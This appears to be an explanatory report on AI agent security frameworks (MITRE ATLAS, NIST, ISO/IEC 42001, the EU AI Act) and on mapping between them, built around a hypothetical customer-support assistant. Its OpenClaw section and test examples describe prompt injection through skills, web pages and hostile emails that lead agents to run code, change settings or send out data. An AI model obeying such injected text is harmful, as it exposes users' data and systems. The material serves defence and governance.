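ATLAS covered some attacks on AI agents as early as October 2023, the date of its record for AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation. The main expansion began with the September 2025 release, which MITRE worked on with Zenity, a company that specialises in securing AI agents. Fourteen of the current entries were created on 30 September 2025. They cover ways to corrupt an agent's memory, change its configuration, find out which tools it has, steal the passwords it uses, and collect or send out data through it. A month later, MITRE added six mitigations for agents, including limits on permissions and human approval of actions.

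| | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 |

The extra tactic is Lateral Movement, which MITRE added in October 2025. MITRE warns in the tactic's description that agents make good targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user's account.

Much of the growth came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024 so that its member companies could help improve ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also added a maturity filter to the website and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Its members began work on threat emulation, in which a team replays a known attack against its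 own system. The first scenarios included prompt injection against a company chatbot, which is similar to the attack the owners of the support assistant would want to try.

Later releases have added entries and drawn finer distinctions. Since July 2026, AML.T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning has had separate sub-techniques for a tool's description, its code and the answers it returns. MITRE distinguishes it from AML.T0099 AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which would apply if the assistant's document search worked correctly but returned a refund rule that someone had planted. The distinction affects the repair, because a company can replace a poisoned tool, but to deal with poisoned data it has to find out who can write to the document store.

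MITRE publishes the ATLAS data in STIX, a common format for exchanging threat information, and in a format for Navigator, a web application where teams can colour and annotate the matrix of tactics and techniques. A security team could use Navigator to mark the techniques that the support assistant is exposed to, then update the markings when MITRE releases a new version.

### The OpenClaw investigation

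OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can run programs, read files and use a person's accounts, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. It became popular within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026, and security researchers began to find problems almost at once. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases, the earliest 15 days old.

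| Case study | What researchers showed |
|---|---|
| AML.CS0048, 25 January | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet. An outsider could read stored passwords and give the agent orders |
| AML.CS0049, 26 January | A skill in a public registry could hide instructions that made the agent run code on the user's machine |
| AML.CS0050, 1 February | One click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the agent's settings and take over the computer |
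| AML.CS0051, 3 February | Text on a web page could make the agent run a program and then keep taking orders from a distant server |

MITRE broke each case into steps, matched the steps to techniques, and drew a graph of the routes through the system. The table lists 14 techniques under nine tactics, from Initial Access to Impact. For each technique, it gives the feature of OpenClaw that made the attack possible, the maturity level and any mitigations. Under Persistence, for example, MITRE notes that OpenClaw stored text from web pages in the same memory as its user's commands, without marking which deserved more trust. That detail is more useful to an engineer than the technique's name, AI Agent Context Poisoning, because it shows what needs to change.

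The graph was meant to reveal chokepoints. A chokepoint is a technique that many routes pass through, so that one good defence there blocks several attacks. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, uses the word for the techniques "that adversaries rely on". The report itself names the ones that recurred:

- prompt injection, both direct and indirect
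- the use of the agent's tools
- changes to the agent's configuration.

These are plausible places to defend, but the evidence that they are chokepoints is weak. Researchers produced all four cases, so the counts reflect what they chose to try in two weeks. MITRE nevertheless suggests using the most frequent techniques to identify the likeliest vulnerabilities, and maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. Frequency across four demonstrations isn't enough evidence to identify the likeliest vulnerabilities. A chokepoint must also be hard to bypass, and the malicious-link attack took over the computer by changing settings, without needing to manipulate the model with a prompt.

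MITRE listed no defence for one of the three points, changes to the configuration. It gives the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation", as it does for malicious links and for escape from the agent's sealed-off environment to the host computer.

MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", which overstates their novelty. Six entries in the July file date from 30 January 2026 and probably make up most of the seven. Four of them, including Escape to Host and Malicious Link, refer to existing ATT&CK techniques. These four were new to ATLAS, and the agent gave attackers a new way to carry them out, but defenders of ordinary computers have known about them for years.

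At least some of the attacks that researchers had warned about and demonstrated later happened to real people. In February, MITRE rated the destruction of data through an agent's tools as Demonstrated, and by July it had changed the rating to Realized. MITRE now also rates the publication of poisoned agent tools as Realized, citing a report of malicious skills that stole cryptocurrency from OpenClaw users.

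OpenClaw's developers have since adopted the same vocabulary. Their *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* combines ATLAS with diagrams of how data moves through the agent. The project's community maintains it as a draft, and outsiders can add threats to it.

Prompt injection and tool use matter most for the support assistant. The recipient check in the email tool defends against tool misuse. Configuration changes matter less at present because none of the assistant's tools can edit its system prompt or settings. They would matter more if an engineer gave it a tool for updating its own instructions.

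### What nobody reports

ATLAS can only include attacks that someone has described. MITRE accepts case studies from outsiders and runs a database where organisations can share incidents, but a company that has lost customer data may prefer to stay silent. Security vendors have an incentive to publicise attacks, because a striking demonstration advertises their skill. These vendors include Palo Alto Networks, Zenity and HiddenLayer, whose researchers carried out the web-page attack on OpenClaw.

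The catalogue therefore probably leans towards clever attacks on popular products. A dull attack, such as a former employee using an old password to read an assistant's logs, is less likely to become a case study. This bias also affects any research that uses ATLAS cases as data, including work that classifies them by OWASP entry.

### NIST's taxonomy sorts the same attacks differently

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, when in the system's life cycle they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST released this draft, Special Publication 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The latest final edition is still NIST AI 100-2 E2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), published in March 2025.

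NIST's earlier edition already grouped attacks into broad classes. For predictive systems, it listed evasion, which alters an input so that the model gets it wrong; poisoning, which corrupts what the model learns from; and privacy attacks, which extract information. For generative systems, it added misuse, in which someone gets a model to serve a harmful purpose. The new draft concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately.

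An attacker who emails the support assistant to steal private records targets a system already in use. They can write to the mailbox but not to the code, and may know nothing about the model. An attacker who corrupts the model's training data acts much earlier and needs access that only the outside provider controls. The appliance company can test for the first attack itself but has to ask the provider about the second.

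Considering how much an attacker knows about the system is useful for planning tests. A tester who has seen the system prompt and the list of tools will usually find more than one who can only send emails, and a report should state which kind of tester ran the test. ATLAS covers some of this in separate entries, such as AML.T0044 Full AI Model Access, but does not specify the attacker's knowledge for every attack.

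The NIST taxonomy and ATLAS also draw on different evidence. NIST based its taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, so the taxonomy can include attacks that nobody has yet tried outside a laboratory. It has no step-by-step case studies like those in ATLAS. NIST is a better starting point for deciding what kinds of attacker to consider, while ATLAS is more useful for investigating a suspicious log entry.

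The draft uses "SI" where earlier editions had "AI", and NIST (2026) expands it as "Super Intelligence" in the bulletin announcing the draft. NIST gives no reason for the change. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but the draft is about the security of machine learning systems in general, and its keywords still include "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot". For practical purposes, "SI system" can be read as "AI system". Text searches and automated term matching should cover both abbreviations.

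### Mitigations are advice

Each ATLAS mitigation has a description, a category (policy, AI engineering or conventional security) and the stages of a system's life at which it applies. The level of detail varies. For AML.M0030 (Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data), MITRE recommends limiting an agent's use of tools once untrusted text has entered the model's input. It suggests developers "consider" blocking automatic tool use or asking the user to confirm, depending on how serious the consequences could be.

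Taken literally, this would switch off the support assistant, because every email comes from outside the company and so every task begins with untrusted text. The engineers have to decide which actions stay available, perhaps looking up the record of the customer who wrote in and replying to that customer's address. The recipient check also fits AML.M0033 Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components, which calls for validation outside the agent, but MITRE can't know which addresses this company should allow.

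MITRE's advice on human approval leaves similar room for judgement. In AML.M0029 Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions, MITRE advises matching approvals to the consequences of the task. One company might require a person to approve every refund and another only refunds above $500, and both could fairly claim to follow the advice.

The most procedural mitigation is AML.M0035 AI Red Team, which MITRE added in July 2026. It describes how to agree on the limits of a test, record what happened, assign each finding to an owner and test again after the repair. An auditor could check these steps only if the company had first adopted them as its own rules. ATLAS recommends red teaming but does not require it, set an interval between tests or define a pass, so the appliance company could leave its assistant untested without breaking any requirement.

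## Governance standards: what an organisation must do and show

A company has to follow MITRE's advice on red teaming only if its own rules, a contract or a law requires it. Governance documents supply the wording for such requirements. The four kinds in use differ mainly in what the organisation must produce and who, if anyone, checks it.

| Kind of document | Example | What goes in | What the organisation produces | Who checks |
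|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | An AI system's purpose, setting and possible harms | A list of risks, measurements, and a decision on each risk | Nobody, unless a customer or public agency asks |
| Certifiable management system | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The organisation's AI activities, roles and risks | Policies, assessments, a list of chosen controls, records of reviews | A certification body |
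| Catalogue of controls | AI Controls Matrix; AIUC-1 | A particular service or agent | An answer and evidence for each control | The organisation itself or an outside auditor |
| Law | EU AI Act | A system's intended purpose and the company's role in supplying it | Technical documentation, logs, a declaration of conformity | Often the supplier before sale, and public authorities afterwards |

### Voluntary guidance: the NIST framework

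NIST published AI RMF 1.0 in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, its use is voluntary. The framework consists of outcomes, which are short statements of what an organisation should have achieved, and it leaves the method open. Applied to the support assistant, its four functions would work roughly like this:

- **Govern:** The company decides who may approve an AI system's permissions and who can switch it off.
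- **Map:** The team writes down what the assistant is for, who can reach it and what could go wrong. At this point someone should notice that strangers can write to the mailbox and that the email tool accepts any address.
- **Measure:** A tester attacks the assistant and records the results. One outcome, Measure 2.7, deals specifically with security and resilience.
- **Manage:** The company decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each risk, and acts on the decision.

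Suppose the tester sends 200 hostile emails, and 14 of them get the model to request a message to an outside address. All 14 messages go out. The engineers add the recipient check and the tester repeats the exercise. The model may still make 14 bad requests, but none succeeds. The team should record both the number of bad requests, which describes the model, and the number that succeed, which describes the application. AI RMF 1.0 has no passing score for either, so the company has to decide how many failures it will tolerate.

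In July 2024 NIST added AI 600-1, a profile that adapts the general framework to generative AI. It has twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions, each tied to one of the four functions (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). The risk areas include information security, which covers prompt injection; confabulation, which is NIST's name for hallucination; and components from outside suppliers. All three apply to the assistant, but Dhiman thinks the profile deals only partly with agents.

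NIST does not certify companies against the framework. A company that claims to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is describing its own work, and the claim is only as credible as the records that support it. Legislation can still give the framework legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, let companies cite the framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a defence against enforcement.

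On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework for public comment, under the name SI Risk Management Framework. The graphic in the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September, which told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST is updating its communications to comply, which also explains the wording of its draft taxonomy of attacks. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. A company therefore has no reason to rename its register of AI systems.

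### A certifiable management system: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, and its requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. The organisation:

1. defines which activities and AI systems the management system covers (Clause 4)
2. gives senior managers responsibility and adopts an AI policy (Clause 5)
3. assesses risks, chooses controls and sets objectives (Clause 6)
4. provides trained people, resources and documents (Clause 7)
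5. carries out the plans (Clause 8)
6. monitors results, audits itself and reports to management (Clause 9)
7. corrects failures and improves the system (Clause 10).

The cycle then starts again. Companies certified for information security under ISO/IEC 27001 will recognise it because the two standards share a structure, and these companies can combine the meetings, audits and paperwork for both.

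Annex A contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. They cover such matters as roles, data, suppliers, event logs and the effects of AI systems on people. The organisation compares the controls it has chosen with this list and records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which gives a reason for including or leaving out each one. Four rows for the appliance company might look like this:

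| Annex A control | Included? | Reason and present state |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities | Yes | The head of customer support owns the assistant; nobody yet owns the email tool's permissions |
| A.6.2.8 AI system recording of event logs | Yes | The activity log stores tool calls and sent messages |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | No | The company does not train or adapt models |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Yes | An outside company provides the model; software engineering reviews the contract each year |

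An auditor might reasonably ask why preparing the manuals and refund rules in the document store doesn't count in the third row. The table also shows how general the controls are. An engineer reading the first row would find no instruction to restrict the list of recipients, though a competent owner of the permission might think of it.

An outside certification body then audits the organisation in two stages. Auditors first review its documents and readiness, then interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the documented processes. The organisation has to deal with any serious failures before it gets a certificate. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

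A certificate is good evidence that the organisation had a working process for finding and handling AI risks within the stated scope at the time of the audit, but it is poor evidence about any one application. The scope is worth checking carefully, because a company could certify the department that builds its product recommendations and leave out customer support, and a buyer who sees only the logo on a website would not know.

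### Catalogues of controls

A catalogue of controls is closer to the level at which engineers work. The best known in general security is NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It covers threats ranging from hostile attacks to human error and natural disasters. NIST distinguishes the strength of a safeguard from confidence that it works. The assistant's recipient check might be strong in design, but the company would have little reason to be confident in it until somebody had tried to get round it.

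The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. Its first edition had 243 control objectives in 18 areas. An organisation picks the objectives that apply to its service, answers a matching questionnaire and can publish the answers in the alliance's registry.

The matrix also divides responsibility among the companies that supply a service. For the support assistant, the model provider would be responsible for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the appliance company would be responsible for what the application can do with customers' records. Without this division, each company might assume the other has put a control in place when neither has. But a completed questionnaire mainly shows what a supplier claims. An outside assessment adds confidence, and it adds more if the assessor tested the control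 than if they only read a policy.

AIUC-1 puts more emphasis on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched this standard for agents in July 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An agent's supplier provides policies, configurations and logs, and submits the agent for technical tests. An accredited auditor reviews the results. Certificates last a year, and the tests continue at least quarterly during that time.

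Because of those tests, AIUC-1 provides more direct evidence about an application than any other scheme in the table. A pass shows that one version of an agent withstood one set of attacks, but not how the agent would fare against other attacks or after an engineer connects another tool. The company behind the standard also has mixed incentives. As an insurer, it loses money if its tests fail to predict claims, which should encourage rigour, but it gains when more suppliers seek certification.

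### Law: the EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The EU AI Act imposes most of its requirements on systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The rest serve purposes listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and credit scoring. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned data, inputs designed to make a model go wrong, and attacks on confidentiality.

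The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must assess it against the requirements, write the technical documentation and declare conformity. For many Annex III systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Dhiman notes that critics see this reliance on self-assessment and uneven enforcement between countries as weaknesses of the Act. Public authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties and up to 7%, the Act's highest limit, for prohibited practices.

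EU lawmakers have postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards meant to support the Act were late. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package agreed on 7 May 2026, the duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original date for most of the Act's remaining provisions was 2 August 2026.

A support assistant that answers questions about spare parts is not on the Annex III list, so Article 15 does not apply to it. If the company operates in the EU, it must still make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. If the company used the same software to rank job applicants, the system would probably become high-risk in law because of its new purpose, even though the email tool and the shared account would be no more dangerous than before. An unlisted system can therefore leak every customer's address without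 breaching Article 15, although data protection law would still apply.

A provider that issues a declaration of conformity accepts legal responsibility for meeting the requirements, but a public authority may not have tested the system.

### Documents between management and engineering

A manager who has assessed the risk of a data leak still needs to know which technical safeguards to require. Three projects address this need, but only one has produced a finished document.

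ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, gives organisations of any size guidance on security threats specific to AI systems and how to detect and reduce them (ISO/IEC, 2026). The consultancy IsecT reports in *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each. It also describes an annex that maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and the assets they affect. The appliance company could use the standard to replace a vague line in its risk assessment, such as "misuse of the assistant", with named attacks and possible safeguards.

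IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The support assistant could, for example, mix up two customers without any attacker being involved, or pass on a false refund rule that an employee had planted. The company would still need the OWASP entries on excessive agency and misinformation to identify such cases. The standard is also only guidance, so a supplier's claim to be "certified to 27090" is either mistaken or deliberately misleading.

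NIST's Cyber AI Profile is still a draft. It adapts the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use for ordinary computer security. NIST accepted comments on the preliminary draft from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft's three focus areas are protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI to defend computer systems (Defend) and resisting attackers who use AI (Thwart). Only Secure concerns the support assistant directly, though Thwart might lead the company to expect more convincing hostile emails.

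Participants at a January workshop raised problems that the next draft will have to address. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists among them the need for consistent AI terms and doubts about how long the profile would stay up to date. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. Its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

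The control overlays are the most technical of the three projects. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) outlined the method in January. It matches the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy to existing controls, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selected controls to AI. NIST assumes that the organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme and has implemented its standard set of controls for systems of moderate impact.

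One control in the outline, AC-06 Least Privilege, is partly worked out. For predictive AI, NIST recommends giving "users, services, models, and pipelines" only the access they need for their tasks. Under the same principle, the support assistant would no longer use the shared account that reads every customer's record, but one that can open only the record of the customer who wrote in. This restriction is much easier to test than a general duty to manage AI risk.

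The outline also includes eleven sample controls. It marks no changes to the wording of the controls themselves, but adapts each control's explanation and, for vulnerability scanning, a value that the organisation sets. This suggests that much of AI security is applying familiar controls to unfamiliar components. The evidence is thin, though, because the sample is illustrative and covers only predictive AI. NIST also asked reviewers whether the catalogue needed new controls.

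NIST plans five volumes, with the one on agents last, so companies that run agents will have to wait for it. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It intended to publish the first two volumes as full drafts by the end of June 2026. It renamed the project on 20 October, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still offers only the January outline for download.

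According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position in responses to a NIST inquiry about AI agents was that the agency should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft both took this position. Large companies have already paid to adopt the existing frameworks, so their preference is partly self-interested. But a small company would also find it easier to adjust a control it knows than to learn another framework.

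### One attempt to reconcile three frameworks

A company under all these pressures can end up keeping separate records for its certificate, its internal risk process and its lawyers. Dhiman, a technical programme manager, tried to solve this problem in an August 2026 paper on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act.

In a document analysis, Dhiman extracted roles, risk concepts, controls and evidence requirements from the three texts, matched them, and grouped the matches into eight domains. The table lists each domain with its AI Act articles. The last column gives a suggested record for the support assistant that could serve all three frameworks, if all three applied.

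| Domain | EU AI Act | Possible record for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and organisational governance | Article 17 | A signed decision on what the email tool may do |
| Risk and impact assessment | Article 9 | An analysis of what a hostile email could cause |
| Data governance and quality | Article 10 | A list of who may edit the document store |
| Transparency, documentation and records | Articles 11–13 and 50 | A description of the system, with its activity log |
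| Human oversight and autonomy | Article 14 | A rule on which replies need approval |
| Robustness, accuracy and security | Article 15 | Results of the tests with hostile emails |
| Monitoring over the system's life | Articles 72 and 73 | Incident reports and repairs |
| Suppliers and general-purpose models | Duties on model providers and supply chains | The contract with the model's provider |

Dhiman also compares the three frameworks in five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, their controls, and the evidence they call for. Each control should link back to its sources and forward to its evidence. When lawmakers change a deadline, the company can then update one entry without reorganising the rest.

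The frameworks do not become interchangeable as a result. Dhiman identifies several differences that no mapping can remove:

- **Legal force:** An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows certain officially recognised European standards will enjoy a presumption of conformity, but those standards are not yet in place.
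- **Subject:** ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation, the NIST framework organises the work of managing risk, and the AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. A company-wide data policy may satisfy an auditor without showing that one system's data meets Article 10.
- **Risk:** The AI Act assigns a risk class largely by intended purpose, while users of the NIST framework assess risk in context. A credit-scoring system can be high-risk in law even if the bank's own measurements show little remaining danger.
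- **Enforcement:** Authorities can fine a company under the AI Act. A certification body can withdraw a certificate, and nobody enforces the NIST framework directly.

Dhiman recommends recording the risk verdicts separately and never averaging them. This is sound advice because an average of "high-risk in law" and "low measured risk" would describe neither the company's duties nor the danger to its customers.

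The eight domains have weaker support. They are one person's reading of the documents, and Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet validated them in the field. They are also too coarse for security work. Nearly every threat in ISO/IEC 27090 would fall under the robustness, accuracy and security domain, so a company could fill that domain with accuracy tests and still have no evidence about prompt injection. The domains work reasonably well for organising records, but a security team will need to divide this one much more finely.

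### A certified company with an insecure application

Critics of certification object that a company can hold a certificate and still run an insecure application. With the support assistant, this could happen without any dishonesty. The company includes the assistant in the scope of its management system. Its risk team notes that a reply might reach the wrong person but rates the risk as low because no customer has complained. A manager with the proper authority accepts the risk, signs the form and sets a review date. An auditor could question the reasoning but has no duty to send the assistant a hostile email, so the company gets its certificate even though the email tool still accepts any address.

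The objection extends beyond ISO/IEC 42001. *From Models to Services* considers seven groups of frameworks and regulations and finds that none covers, from the customer's side, what the review calls service integrity, which means that the provider runs the model the customer has paid for and bills for it correctly. If the assistant's model provider quietly substituted a cheaper model that was easier to fool, the appliance company could have complete documentation and still not know about the change.

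ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems and doesn't test products. The rules for certification bodies forbid companies to use a management system certificate in a way that implies a product has passed. Buyers and sales departments who treat the certificate as a product test therefore bear some of the blame, though this doesn't help a customer whose address has leaked.

They can also point out that a management system works over time. After a leak, a certified company has to find the cause, correct it and check that the correction worked, and auditors return each year to see whether it did. A company without such a system might apologise to the customer and leave the tool unchanged. But the process starts only when someone notices a problem, and a successful attacker has good reason to avoid being noticed. Comparing security failures at similar companies with and without certificates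 would be one way to test this reply. Dhiman's proposed research would instead measure duplicated controls and detected gaps, which are easier to count but are weaker evidence of safety.

A better reason for keeping the standards general is that methods for protecting language models change quickly, and the evidence for many of them is limited. *From Models to Services* examines 50 defences and finds that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks. If the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 had required a particular filter for hostile prompts, companies might still be installing it for their auditors long after attackers had learned to evade it. That argument is much weaker for the recipient check, because least privilege was established security practice long before language models, and it applies to an agent's email tool as much as to an employee's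 account.

The company can close much of the gap itself. It could require a tester to try to make each agent send data to an outside address before the agent goes live, and to repeat the test after every change to the agent's tools. Once that rule is part of the management system, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can record a missing test as a failure.

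## How a mapping between frameworks is built

The appliance company may want to use one test of its email tool in an engineer's report, a threat analyst's notes and an auditor's file. To do that, it needs a crosswalk, which is a table or dataset that maps entries in one framework to entries in another. Deciding what each row means is harder than filling in the identifiers.

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), usually called IR 8477, sets out NIST's method. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan complain in it that many mappings record that two entries are related but not how. The reader has to go back to both documents to find out whether the entries are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap.

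### Building one row

A mapper starts with the purpose of the mapping, which Scarfone and colleagues suggest writing down in a sentence. For the support assistant, the sentence could be "The engineers need to know which controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue would help reduce the risks in OWASP's LLM list." From this, the mapper knows who will use the mapping, what kinds of entry to compare and in which direction.

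The mapper also has to decide which relationships to record and in how much detail. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, because weak ones would make the rest hard to find. SP 800-53 has 20 families of controls, and a mapping to whole families would be quick to make, but an engineer would learn only that excessive agency is related to access control.

The next step is to state which editions are being mapped, here the 2026 LLM list and Revision 5 of SP 800-53. Respan points out that "LLM06" without a year could mean either excessive agency or unbounded consumption.

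The mapper then compares what the entries mean, not just their titles. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a review by the compliance data company TheArtOfService of its own errors, gives an example. The German cloud security standard C5 has a criterion called "Access to cloud customer data", which requires cloud providers to tell customers within 72 hours that someone has accessed their data. The company's data had wrongly linked it to controls that restrict access in eight other frameworks.

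For example, a mapping might pair LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency with the SP 800-53 control AC-06 Least Privilege, which limits access to what a task needs. Of OWASP's three causes of excessive agency, AC-06 addresses permissions and helps with functionality, but it does not address autonomy. An email tool that can write only to the right customer could still send a message promising that customer money without anyone's approval.

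The mapper now names the relationship and gives a reason for it. The finished row might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| From | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
| To | AC-06 Least Privilege, SP 800-53 Revision 5 |
| Relationship | The control supports reducing the risk, in part |
| Reason | It limits what the assistant's accounts and tools can reach, but does not settle which actions need approval |
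| Made by | Software engineering, with the date |
| Checked by | Security team, with the date |

A second person should be involved early in the mapping. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a representative sample together with the statement of purpose, which reduces individual bias and inconsistent decisions. They also suggest examining pairs in the opposite direction, since this can reveal relationships that the mapper missed. OWASP has published a crosswalk that maps its agentic list to AIUC-1 and AIUC-1 back to the list.

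Medicine has stricter mapping practices. SNOMED International's *General quality assurance principles for maps*, written for a clinical vocabulary, calls for a record of who made and reviewed each map, when and by what method, and for acceptance criteria such as a minimum level of agreement between reviewers. Software can draft rows of a mapping, but people still need to check them. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* offers a semi-automatic way to map AI risks and strongly recommends careful review of the result before use.

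### Relationships as sets

IR 8477 borrows five relationships from set theory. To apply them to risks and attacks, a mapper can treat each entry as the set of all the events it covers. For two entries A and B:

| Relationship | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A = B: the two cover the same events | LLM06:2025 and LLM03:2026, both Excessive Agency, whose text changed little |
| Subset | A ⊂ B: B covers everything in A and more | AML.T0034 Cost Harvesting, within LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption |
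| Superset | A ⊃ B: A covers everything in B and more | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, which contains AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection and also covers accidents |
| Intersecting | A and B share some events, but each has others of its own | LLM04:2026 Supply Chain and ASI04:2026 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Disjoint | A ∩ B = ∅: they share nothing | LLM07:2026 Misinformation and AML.T0012 Valid Accounts |

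The supply chain entries intersect because both cover an unsafe component inside an agent. Only the LLM entry covers a tampered model in a chatbot that has no tools, and only the agentic entry covers reliance on an untrustworthy outside agent. Another mapper could dispute some of these judgements.

Each row also needs a rationale, which states whether the mapper compared the entries' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). The relationship between two entries can depend on the rationale. For example, two NIST frameworks have almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Their wording intersects, but their meaning is equal if both words refer to the same people. If the row gave only "intersects", a reader couldn't tell whether the sentences differed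 in meaning or only in wording.

### A control does not overlap with a risk

The five relationships work well when both entries describe the same kind of thing. A risk entry and an attack technique can both be read as sets of harmful events, although the match is sometimes loose. Excessive agency, for example, is a weakness that a technique may exploit. But a control is a remedy for a risk, so it makes little sense to ask how much content the two share.

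IR 8477 has another style of mapping for entries that help to achieve one another. A supports B when applying A, alone or with other measures, achieves B in whole or in part. The mapper can add one of three properties:

- **Example of:** A is one way to achieve B, and there are others.
- **Integral to:** nobody can achieve B without A.
- **Precedes:** A has to be in place before work on B can start.

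This doesn't quite fit risks either, since nobody wants to achieve excessive agency. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles can't map the parts of a technology to catalogued threats and countermeasures, and they allow custom styles. A simple solution is to restate the risk as a goal, such as "the assistant has no more power than its task needs". AC-06 is integral to that goal. The recipient check is only an example of a way to reach it, because the engineers could instead remove the address field from the tool and have the application fill in the customer's address. "AC-06 supports LLM03:2026" then means "AC-06 helps to make excessive agency less likely or less harmful".

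A bare table hides all of this:

| OWASP entry | Mapped to |
|---|---|
| LLM03:2026 | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| LLM03:2026 | AC-06 Least Privilege |

The two rows look alike, but the first describes how an attacker could exploit the assistant's excess power, and the second describes how the company could reduce it. A tester who reproduces AML.T0086 has therefore found a weakness, while an auditor who confirms AC-06 has some evidence of protection. Compliance software that turned a row green whenever someone attached a record would mark a successful attack as progress.

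Adding a label to a mapping helps only if the label is right. The Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue of controls, publishes mappings that follow IR 8477 and include both a rationale and a relationship. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) covers OWASP's list for web applications. It pairs the risk Broken Access Control with the control Continuous Monitoring, with "Functional" as the rationale and "Intersects With" as the relationship. Taken literally, these labels mean that breaking access control and monitoring a system have partly similar results. "Supports" would have been a better choice of relationship.

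The same label makes sense in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), because both items it links are things an organisation does. One is an outcome about understanding and managing legal requirements, and the other is a control on legal and contractual compliance.

### Why mappings do not chain

Suppose A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5} and C = {5, 6, 7}. A and B overlap because they share 3, and B and C overlap because they share 5, but A and C have no elements in common.

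The same thing can happen with an OWASP entry, an ATLAS technique and an ISO control. In the table, each number stands for an event that could affect the support assistant. A tick for the control, A.10.3 Suppliers in ISO/IEC 42001, means that reviewing suppliers would help prevent that event.

| Event | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | A.10.3 Suppliers |
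|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model confuses two customers, and the email tool sends one of them the other's order history | ✓ | | |
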